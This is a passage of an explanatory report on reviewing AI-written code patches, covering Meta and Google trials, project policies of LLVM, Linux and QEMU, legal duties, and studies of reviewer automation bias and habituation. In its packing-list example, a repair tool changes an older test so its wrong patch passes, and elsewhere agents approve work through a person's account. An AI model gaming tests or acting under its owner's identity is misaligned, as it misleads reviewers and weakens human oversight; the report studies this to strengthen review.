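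A vague issue report is another reason for a tool to decline to write a patch. *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) used 1,699 issues that experienced developers had rated for clarity. By the strictest of three ratings, 650 were too vague to act on. Six AI models from the first half of 2025 declined only 2% to 27% of those. A tool that declines a vague report can ask the person who wrote it for the missing detail, which takes less of a developer's time than reading a patch based on a guess.

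### When to show a patch, and to whom

Someone still has to review a patch that passes the filters. A person who knows the code and is already thinking about it will usually read the patch faster and be less likely to miss a fault.

Bloomberg built a tool called B-Assist in 2023 to suggest fixes to developers. Williams and colleagues held that a suggestion should arrive at the right time, go to the right person and concern the work in hand. They first surveyed 34 colleagues. Only 12% preferred to receive automatic fixes as new pull requests, while 36% wanted them inside a pull request that was already open. For a change of about 100 lines, 32% said they would review up to five suggestions and another 32% said up to ten.

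When an engineer opens a pull request, Bloomberg's systems build the code and run several analysis and repair tools on it. B-Assist takes the patches those tools produce and keeps only the ones that affect lines the engineer has just changed or lines nearby. It posts each as a comment that the engineer can accept with one click. The code's author and reviewers see these comments, and they are expecting feedback anyway. However, B-Assist can't offer a complete fix if part of it belongs in a file the engineer hasn't touched.

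Williams and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 74.56%, based on asking 11 engineers what they would do with each of ten chosen suggestions, not on live use. The figure includes suggestions that the engineers would edit first. All 11 would have accepted the four suggestions about formatting and dependencies. For one that removed unused code, 73% preferred to make the change themselves. The contrast with the 5–8% for unprompted pull requests is weak evidence about the effect of timing, because the tools, the changes and the way of asking were all different.

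*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers in their everyday work. The researchers, some of whom work at JetBrains, added unprompted suggestions about code quality to one of the company's programming editors. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after they committed changes. They opened 31% of those that appeared because they had just turned down an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One developer said these felt "like advertisement". Developers did not necessarily accept the suggestions they opened, and the study covered only 229 suggestions, none of them specifically patches for reported bugs.

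Google's more recent FlowAgent also offers fixes to the author of a change while the work is fresh. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes how it starts automatically when a test fails on a change that the developer has not yet submitted to the shared code. It first checks whether it supports that kind of change, then runs an AI agent and puts the result through safety filters. The developer can preview the fix and apply it in Google's code review tool or editor.

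The strongest evidence on who should see a patch comes from two randomised trials at Meta. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) studied a tool separate from the company's Engineering Agent. When a reviewer asks for a change in a comment, the tool writes a patch to make it. The tool was meant to save the code's author work, and the trials tested whether it slowed anyone down.

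In the first trial, in October and November 2024, both the author and the reviewer saw the patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review than in a control group that had no AI patches, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. The total time from submission to closing rose by 3.0%, which could be due to chance. Interviews and usage data suggested that reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking patches that the tool had based on their own comments, so they were reviewing the AI's code as well as their colleague's.

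Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, and left them visible to the author. In the second trial, none of the three measures differed significantly from the control group, and the estimated increases were all below 1.3%. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% before.

Collapsing the patches probably helped because authors applied only about a fifth of the ones they saw. A reviewer who checked every patch was therefore mostly reading code that nobody would use. After the change, the author chose first, and any patch they applied became part of the pull request, which still needed a reviewer's approval.

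The trials measured time but not faults, so they can't show whether the reviewers' extra checking kept out any bad patches. Maddila and colleagues note that Google's tool for the same task instead has the reviewer approve each fix before the author sees it. Google reported how often reviewers approved the fixes, but not how long this took them.

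## When should a developer accept, change or reject a patch, and who is responsible?

A developer who receives a patch learns little from the fact that it passed the tests, because nearly every patch she sees has passed some. Five other conditions tell her more:

1. Someone, or the tool itself, has reproduced the fault, and the patch makes it disappear.
2. The explanation gives the cause of the fault, not only the place where the program failed.
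3. The patch changes what the repair requires and nothing else.
4. The existing tests are as strict as they were before.
5. The reviewer understands the patch well enough to say what the program will now do.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has made the first condition a written rule. Its *AI Coding Assistants* page requires AI tools to try to reproduce any bug that is not trivial, and to stop if the bug is not real. The tool must then check its fix by trying to reproduce the bug again or by repeating its whole analysis, and drop any fix that fails. It must also state what it could not build, test or reproduce, because maintainers were losing too much time to untested fixes.

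### A crash on the packing list

Every morning the online shop prints a list of orders to pack:

```python
def packing_list(orders):
    lines = []
    for order in orders:
        lines.append(f"{order.id}: {order.address.postcode}")
    return lines
```

One morning the program crashes with a null-pointer error, because an order has no address and `order.address` is therefore `None`, Python's missing value. The repair tool proposes a guard, a check that skips the step when the value is missing:

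```python
    for order in orders:
        if order.address is None:
            continue
        lines.append(f"{order.id}: {order.address.postcode}")
```

The program no longer crashes, but the order is lost. The customer has paid, nobody packs her parcel, and no error message alerts the staff. The real cause is in another file. A week earlier, a developer added checkout code that lets customers pay with a saved card, but it does not copy the customer's address into the order.

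Reproducing the fault exposes this only if the test starts early enough. A test that builds an order without an address and passes it to `packing_list` fails before the patch and succeeds after it. A test that buys something with a saved card, as the customer did, and then looks for the order on the list fails both before and after the patch. The second test takes longer to write, but it shows that the patch is wrong.

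The tool might explain that an address can be missing, so the code needs a check, but this only restates the crash. An explanation of the cause would cover why the address was missing and why the crashes began this week. It would also imply that the other affected orders are those paid for with a saved card since the change, which the reviewer could confirm by searching the shop's records.

The guard adds only two lines to one function, while the correct patch changes the checkout, which is more sensitive code. A small patch is therefore not necessarily safe. The scope condition is more useful for catching unrelated additions. If the tool had also reorganised the address code, the reviewer should ask for that change in a separate pull request, since it would need its own tests and justification.

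Suppose an older test requires the list to have one line for every paid order. With the guard in place, the test finds 39 lines for 40 orders, so the tool changes it to count only orders with an address. This removes the requirement that the patch broke, though it looks like routine maintenance in the pull request. Some tests are out of date, as Meta found with its Engineering Agent, so a reviewer can't reject every change to a test. She can ask for a separate reason for each one and read the changed tests before the changed code.

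The reviewer can check that she understands the patch by asking what now happens to an order with no address. She isn't ready to approve the patch if she can't answer. If the answer is that nobody packs the order, she has found the fault without running anything.

The same guard could be correct if the shop sold gift cards by email, because an order might then have no address and not belong on the packing list. The function doesn't show which situation applies, so someone has to know or find out what a missing address means in this shop.

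### Accept, edit, send back or reject

If all five conditions hold, the developer can accept the patch. If not, the right response depends on what is missing.

Editing a patch makes sense when the tool has found the cause of the bug and the developer already knows what else to change, such as using the project's standard error message. Editing is usually quicker than explaining the correction to the tool, but it makes the developer a co-author, so someone else should check her changes.

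A developer should send a patch back when it may be right but lacks evidence, and she should say what evidence she needs. The best evidence depends on the change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. Respondents wanted a test that fails before a fix and passes after it, benchmarks for a claimed speed gain, screenshots for a display change, and a plan for undoing a database change. Extra rounds of review take time, and a study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If a second attempt still addresses the wrong cause, the developer will often save time by writing the fix herself.

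A developer should reject a patch that addresses the wrong cause. The guard is such a patch, because no edit to the packing list will put the address back into the order. The crash report and the tool's notes may still help whoever repairs the checkout.

An emergency can justify a patch that does not fix the cause. If the crash stops the shop from sending any parcels, the developer could edit the guard so that it reports what it skips:

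```python
        if order.address is None:
            needs_address.append(order.id)
            continue
```

The program would print the `needs_address` list for the staff, who could ring the customers. The developer can merge this version today as long as she keeps the fault report open, because the checkout is still losing addresses.

### The cost of each mistake

A reviewer can accept a bad patch or reject a good one. Once she has read the patch, the reading time is spent, and only two quantities from the earlier calculation matter: the time *v* that a correct patch saves and the loss *L* from a bad one that she accepts. If she now puts the chance that the patch is correct at *p*, accepting it saves *pv* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Rejecting it saves nothing, since a developer then fixes the fault in the usual way. She should accept when

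*p* > *L* / (*v* + *L*)

With the earlier illustrative figures of two hours saved and ten hours lost, the threshold for accepting a patch is 600/720, or 0.83. That is about twice the 0.42 needed to show someone the patch, because a reviewer can still reject a patch that is shown. If a mistake on a help page wasted only half an hour, the threshold for accepting the patch would be 0.2.

A reviewer can also use these figures to decide when to ask for more evidence. Suppose a check that takes time *c* would settle whether the patch is correct. Its average net benefit is the smaller of *pv* and (1 − *p*)*L*, minus *c*. A reviewer who is 70% sure should not accept the patch as it stands, but a 15-minute check would save her a net 69 minutes on average. At 95% she could accept the patch without the check, but checking would still save her a net 15 minutes. At 99% the check would take more time than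 it saved. These savings are upper limits because few checks settle the question completely.

On these figures, accepting one bad patch does as much harm as rejecting five good ones. A team is more likely to notice the bad patch, because it can cause an incident, while a rejected good patch leaves no sign that it would have worked. Reviewers who hear only about bad patches that were accepted will tend to become too strict. A team can look for good patches that were rejected by sampling rejected patches and comparing the behaviour of each with that of the fix developers eventually merged.

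### What to record about an override

When a developer overrides the tool, a short record lets other people check the decision later. It should contain:

- the fault, the patch and the version of the tool that wrote it;
- the decision, and the condition that the patch failed;
- the evidence, such as a test result or a fact that the tool did not have;
- the fix that the team merged instead, once there is one;
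- who decided, and whether that was a person or an agent using the person's account.

For the packing list, the main entry could be: "Rejected. The guard drops paid orders because saved-card checkout does not store the address. Test attached." This takes a minute to write. Without such entries, a team ends up like the open-source projects that Abujadallah and colleagues studied, where half of the rejected fixes had no clear recorded reason. The last item would have let Bashi AI distinguish Manji's own approvals from his agent's.

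If the developer merges a patch that an automated check has blocked, the record also needs the name of the check, the reason for overriding it and a date by which someone will review the decision.

Accepted patches need a record too. Rahman and colleagues propose a "stewardship trace", which records what the tool generated, what a person revised, which checks someone ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. They derived the idea from their survey and did not test it. Filling in all five parts for a one-character fix would probably take longer than reviewing the fix, so a team might use the full trace only for sensitive code.

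### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues published their survey in October 2026. They recruited reviewers through LinkedIn and by emailing people from open-source projects, including some projects known to receive AI-written pull requests. The 239 respondents came from 31 countries, and about half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

Of these reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem. Only 19.2% said they applied the same entry conditions to AI-written and human-written work. Two-thirds wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its automated checks before they looked at it, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would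 maintain the code.

The survey also asked how likely reviewers were to accept a change without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
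| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for restructuring. Tests can confirm the behaviour they cover, but the claim that nothing else has changed depends on the author's knowledge of the code. The gap is small for security code because reviewers wanted an explanation regardless of who wrote it.

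The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and, unlike the first, asked about additional *human* explanation. The survey also recorded only self-reported behavior, so it can't show whether respondents' caution stops bad patches or blocks good ones in practice.

Reviewers' reasons concerned the person submitting the work more than AI itself. Before generated code became common, a careful description suggested that its author understood the change. An AI model can now write one in seconds. In the survey, 64.9% of respondents said that a vague or generic AI-written description made them postpone or skip a review. When asked what made a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, 82.4% gave high importance to a professional response to the first feedback, 81.2% to good evidence of testing, and only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile.

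### The submitter's duty to understand

LLVM, an open-source project that makes compilers and related programming tools, has turned this expectation into a rule. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to. The contributor is always the author, is fully accountable for the work and must be able to answer questions about it. The project strongly recommends that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, and it expects them to label work that contains a substantial amount of generated content.

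LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* is a response to the time spent on review, after the project reported a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025. The project now asks that a contribution be worth more to it than the time it takes to review, which is close to the threshold for showing a patch. Maintainers can label a pull request "extractive" when it takes more of their effort than it is worth, and moderators can lock the discussion if the contributor does not improve the pull request.

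LLVM also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, with one exception so far, for a bot that maintains build files. It forbids using AI to fix issues marked as suitable for newcomers, even if the patch would be correct, because those issues exist to help people learn the code.

The Linux kernel project puts the same responsibility on the submitter. Every patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it. An AI agent may not add that line, because only a person can legally make that certification. Whoever signs must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that people who can't defend a patch should not submit it, and that maintainers may reject such patches without a detailed review.

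It is hard to tell from a patch alone whether the submitter has met the duty to understand it, but a reviewer can check by asking a few questions. In the packing list example, the reviewer could ask why the address was missing. Inside a company, the repair tool may send patches without a human submitter, as Meta's agent does. The first person to see the patch is then its reviewer, and nobody has the submitter's duty to understand it unless the company assigns that duty to someone.

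### Disclosure

Linux kernel developers have also tried to label AI-assisted patches. An earlier version of the kernel's instructions asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to the permanent record of each change. In July 2026, Brauner removed the model's name from the tag because he considered it free advertising for the company selling the model (Brauner, 2026, *coding-assistants*).

By October the developers were discussing whether to drop the tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of 18,533 changes in the version being prepared had the tag, though developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement and others ignored it, so maintainers could not tell from a missing tag whether AI had been used. The instructions stored on 5 November no longer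 call for one.

The kernel's general guidelines still ask people to disclose the tools they used, the parts affected and the testing. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report by the news site LWN.net that maintainers still want this information, but in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches rather than in the permanent record. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to credit the tool as a co-author, according to a message in the kernel's *coding-assistants* discussion.

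In another message in the *coding-assistants* discussion, a developer argued that nobody can prove AI use when the submitter denies it, and that a rule imposing extra scrutiny on people who disclose AI use will lead them to stop disclosing it. Another replied that maintainers who discover hidden AI use will trust the submitter less. Both effects are plausible, but the first is weaker inside a company that runs its own repair tool, since the tool can label every patch automatically.

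LPAR objects that without the tag, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a later defect. But a tag on 10% of changes could not have shown this reliably either.

### Refusing AI-written patches

In June 2025, QEMU, an open-source program that imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a stricter policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. It did so because QEMU contributors make the same kind of certification as kernel contributors, and the project held that they could not safely do this while the copyright and licence status of AI output remained unsettled. Kant (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, called the policy much stricter than LLVM's and noted that it allows exceptions.

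A ban gives maintainers a simple reason to close a pull request, but it is no easier to enforce than disclosure. It also excludes correct patches along with bad ones. That would harm the kernel, where AI fixes accounted for much of one week's test release in November, according to Torvalds (2026) in *Linux 7.4-rc2*. Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, had rejected banning tools a month earlier. In his view, what matters is whether developers understand what they are doing. QEMU's legal objection, however, does not depend on code quality, so better models would not remove it.

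Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which found that 118 had an AI policy. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted work, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but the count does not support this for popular projects.

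### Code owners, senior engineers and the Amazon dispute

A company can also decide who must approve a patch. Under code-owner approval, each part of the code has a named person or team, and the platform blocks a merge until one of them approves it. Some of the reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted this for AI-written changes to logins, permissions and stored passwords. In the shop, the owner of the checkout would have been the best person to ask about the missing address. But the guard changed only the packing list, so a file-based ownership rule would not have required her approval, and the reviewer would still have had to find the cause before knowing to ask her.

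A senior sign-off rule requires an experienced engineer to approve a patch, whatever the code. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced such a rule after a series of failures in its online shop. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that the newspaper had seen an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. A briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

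Amazon disputed this, telling Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. It said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. It described the meeting where staff discussed the failures as a regular weekly review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as fact and did not include the denial.

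The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Managers could have planned the rule and then not adopted it, and an AI tool could have contributed to an incident without writing the code. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has confirmed either explanation. Nobody has published figures from Amazon on whether senior sign-off prevents failures.

Requiring a second signature from a senior engineer may not be a good general rule. It sends more work to the people with the least time, and a senior engineer who does not know the checkout code may miss what its owner would see. Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that experienced reviewers were more suspicious than beginners of AI-written changes relative to human-written ones. That result concerns reviewers' attitudes, not how many faults they find, so it does not rule out a benefit. A second signature can also become a formality if the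 signer approves similar patches all day.

### Legal duties

Projects and employers set the duties in these policies. Legal responsibility falls mostly on the company that sells or runs the software, and it rarely matters whether a person or a tool wrote the patch.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must fix security flaws without delay, supply security updates and test their products regularly. Under the Act, they must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act does not require a person to read each patch, but a manufacturer's duties still apply if an AI tool wrote a faulty one. The Act does not cover volunteers who contribute to an open-source project they are not responsible for.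 It would not normally cover the shop's own website either, because the shop does not sell it as a product.

Financial rules bear more directly on who approves a change. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. It does not mention code review, but auditors commonly check whether someone tested and authorised changes to systems that feed the accounts, and whether the author of a change could also deploy it alone. If the shop were listed in the US, a patch to `delivery_charge` could fall under those controls, but a correction to a help page would not.

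The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. The detailed rules also require those who approve a change to be independent of those who request and carry it out. A bank would struggle to satisfy that rule if an AI agent wrote a patch and then approved it through its owner's account.

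Copyright law applies to every patch, and both LLVM and the kernel make the submitter responsible for ensuring that the code is lawful to contribute. The EU's AI Act has little bearing on ordinary code repair. Its human-oversight requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, and general-purpose repair tools are not on the Act's high-risk list.

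## Do human reviewers catch bad patches?

Human approval protects the software only if the reviewer notices when a patch is wrong. The earlier threshold for showing a patch was based on the assumption that reviewers miss one bad patch in ten. In experiments with known or planted faults, people missed far more, although few of those experiments used patches from current AI agents. Reviewers may also become less careful as they approve more of an agent's work.

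### Debugging with correct and misleading patches

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, asked 40 computer science students to debug nine real faults from open-source Java projects. The students had a median of six years' programming experience, but less than two years of Java. The repair tools (Recoder, SimFix and TBar) predate language-model agents, so the results are out of date on the tools themselves, but they still show how people respond to a wrong patch that passes the tests.

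Each student worked on four of the faults, with about 30 minutes for each. For one fault they had only the project's tests. For the other three they also had a suggested patch, which was either the original developers' fix or a correct or misleading patch from a tool. Every suggestion passed the project's tests, and the students did not know which kind they had. The researchers warned them that a patch could pass all the tests without fixing the bug.

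The table shows what the students submitted. Nine attempts appear in both of the last two rows, because for one fault the tool and the original developers had written the same patch.

| Suggested patch | Correct | Wrong, but passed the tests | Failed a test | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Misleading, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
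| Correct, from the original developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When students had a correct suggestion from either source, they submitted a correct patch 93.3% of the time. When the suggestion was misleading, 67.5% submitted a wrong patch that passed the tests, compared with 15% of students who had no suggestion. Misleading suggestions may also have kept some students from finding the right fix, but the drop from 15 correct patches to 8 could be due to chance.

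Correct suggestions from a tool raised the success rate from 38% to 98%. The paper's headline figure, a 14,000% increase, refers to the odds of success. Correct suggestions also cut the average time from 24.9 minutes to 19.6, while misleading ones made no significant difference.

Whether a tool helps overall depends on how many of its suggestions are correct. On these figures, students would produce more correct fixes with the tool than alone once about 23% of its suggestions were correct, but they would submit fewer wrong patches that pass the tests only once about 78% were correct. Between those two points, a team would get more correct fixes but also more wrong patches that pass the tests. Google's strictest filters raised the success rate to 53%, which would leave a team in that range if its developers behaved like these students.

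Many students had doubts about the misleading patches. They rated them 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct patches, and one wrote that a patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". They often submitted the patch anyway. Students could not explain the fault afterwards in 30 of the 40 attempts with a misleading suggestion, and in 23 of those 30 they had still used the suggestion. With correct suggestions, they could not explain the fault in 27 of 89 attempts, and they had used the suggestion in 20 of those 27. A rule against submitting a patch without explaining the fault would therefore have stopped 23 misleading patches but delayed 20 correct ones.

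More experienced students did no better at spotting misleading patches. But all the participants were students working on unfamiliar code, so this is weak evidence about professionals reviewing patches to programs they maintain.

Eladawy and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with similar results. In 2014, with even older tools, 71% of the patches people submitted were correct when they had a high-quality suggestion, compared with 48% when they knew only where the fault was and 33% when they had a low-quality suggestion. In 2019, researchers gave developers five patches that all passed the tests, only one of which was correct. Those developers were no faster or more accurate than others who had no patches. Offering a choice of patches may therefore be less useful than it sounds, even when one of them is correct.

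### Reviewing after an AI has reviewed

The students were writing fixes, which is different from reviewing someone else's change. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested code review with 29 people who had worked as professional developers. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs not written by AI. Most made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were defects, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

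The participants completed 72 reviews. They did 24 without help, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, whether they worked unaided or started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the reviewers found hardly any others. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, many of them minor. They also looked in fewer places, commenting on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers. Reviewers who received a complete list of the planted issues usually reported everything on it. Neither kind of help saved time or raised reviewers' confidence.

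This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Newer models find many more faults than GPT-4 did, so a review that starts from their comments should catch more. But reviewers would still look mainly at the places the AI had marked, and any fault it missed could get less attention than before. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite the experiment as a caution against trusting AI reviews too much.

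Automation bias can also affect the information that accompanies a patch. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent links a small display change to the wrong issue and the author of the change approves the link without checking. Other agents then write a misleading summary based on that issue and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

If reviewers miss 50% of bad patches instead of 10%, the earlier example's threshold for showing a patch rises from 0.42 to 0.75. A team should not adopt 50% as its own miss rate, because these reviewers were reading unfamiliar programs and most of the planted issues were not bugs. But it has little reason to assume its reviewers miss only 10%.

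### Does knowing that AI wrote the code help?

Newer experiments have mostly tested whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment that comes closest to testing whether reviewers catch bad patches, by Singh and colleagues. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect revisions to a piece of code. Labelling the author as a person or an AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

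In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A sentence in the description said whether the author had used AI, but this made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. However, they rated the same code higher when it came from a "Principal Engineer" than from a "Level 1 Engineer", so reviewers might also rate an agent's patch more favorably when it is submitted under a senior engineer's name.

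The researchers measured opinions and comments, not the number of bugs found. But some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Almost all the participants themselves used AI to write code, and some may not have noticed the sentence about AI.

People may look longer at code with an AI label without examining it differently. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at labelled passages, up to 60% longer for complex ones, but their eyes moved through the code in equally small steps, which the researchers take as a sign that they were just as thorough.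 The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to measure how many of these the participants found.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The experiments do not show that this intention leads reviewers to find more faults.

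An experiment planned in *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) may provide better evidence on misleading fixes. Sixty freelance developers will repair security flaws with and without an AI assistant, and hidden tests will check whether each flaw is gone. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two fixes passed the visible functional tests but left a security problem. Both came from people working without AI, but the pilot was too small to support a conclusion.

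### Approval rates over time

An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show how seeing an agent's patches every week affects a reviewer. One possible effect is habituation, a fall in scrutiny after repeated exposure to similar changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in public GitHub records from January to July 2025. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

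The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Reviewers approved the change in 30.1% of the earlier reviews and 36.8% of the later ones. Both rates are low because a comment-only review does not count as an approval, and a reviewer may comment several times before approving.

Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into ten groups by experience, from each person's first reviews to their latest. The change looks larger when the first group is compared with the last:

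| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on the code fell by 22%. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. This includes the time before the reviewer started reading, so the increase may reflect a longer queue rather than slower reading.

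About half of the reviewers (52%) became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest stayed the same. When Yu and colleagues looked at each agent separately, only the increase for GitHub's Copilot (9.1 percentage points) was clearly larger than chance could explain.

### Habituation or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues accept that better patches may explain part of the increase in approvals, but they think habituation is a better explanation, mainly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable rates left about as many as before.

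The drop in comments is weak evidence that reviewers are reading carelessly. Reviewers have to explain the changes they request, but may have nothing to add when they approve a patch. Better patches would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

The researchers tried to determine whether approval rose because reviewers gained experience or because the agents improved over time. If better agents explained the increase, approval should rise with the date across all reviewers, because everyone would receive the improved patches at about the same time. In their analysis, the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval, and the date did not. But each person's review count also rises over time, and half of the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves little data to separate the two effects.

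Experience with an agent could also improve its patches, because users often learn which tasks suit it and what instructions it needs, as Microsoft's .NET team did. Many reviewers can apply those lessons because they also give the agent its tasks. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had assigned the task.

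Yu and colleagues also compared agent-written code with human-written code in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved it about ten percentage points more often. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were just becoming more lenient overall. The comparison can't show whether reviewers got used to agents' code or the agents improved, since either would raise approval for agents alone. It is also noisy, because the July figure for human-written code rests on only 207 reviews and too few people had enough reviews of both kinds to follow individuals.

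Yu and colleagues had no data on defects, so the most important question, whether the later approvals let through more faults, remains open. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found a decline over time. It suggests better agents and better reviewing as possible explanations, and either would suggest that reviewers' trust was justified. But it does not follow individual reviewers, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' merged changes from the first half of 2025 still needed fixes more often than people's.

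Other evidence suggests that oversight of agents' work has increased. In GitHub data analysed by Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, because reviews can become more common while each one becomes less thorough. The trend also depends on whether developers who check their own agents' work count as reviewers. If they count as authors instead, agents' work gets less independent review than people's.

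On this evidence, reviewers approved more and wrote less, and some of their trust was probably justified. Reading less can be sensible. In the earlier example, a 15-minute check stopped being worthwhile once the reviewer was 99% sure of a patch. But a reviewer who stops checking no longer finds out whether that confidence is still justified.

### Why scrutiny might fall

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain such conflicting results by collecting practitioners' beliefs. They gathered 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the proposed causes were related.

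The cause practitioners mention first is workload, which leads reviewers to skim. Sustained overload also tires them and makes them care less about doing the job well. Another cause is that AI-written code usually looks clean and professional, even when it is wrong. In one practitioner's words, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Reviewers also have nobody to ask why the code was written that way, so they have to work out its purpose themselves.

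Practitioners worry that these causes reinforce each other. A reviewer who skims patches to the shop's checkout learns less about how the checkout works, and is then less able to judge the next patch. Some say reviewers counter this by being deliberately sceptical, reading the agent's code as they would an overconfident beginner's.

These are opinions, and the sample probably contains too many enthusiastic early users and companies selling AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues present the result as a theory for others to test. The remedy depends on whether workload or repetition is the cause. An overloaded reviewer, who may skim from the first day, needs fewer patches, but someone who has become inattentive from repetition may have plenty of time and needs a reason to keep looking. Yu and colleagues found almost no link between how long a pull request had waited and whether the reviewer approved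 it, which is weak evidence against workload as the main cause.

### Keeping reviewers alert

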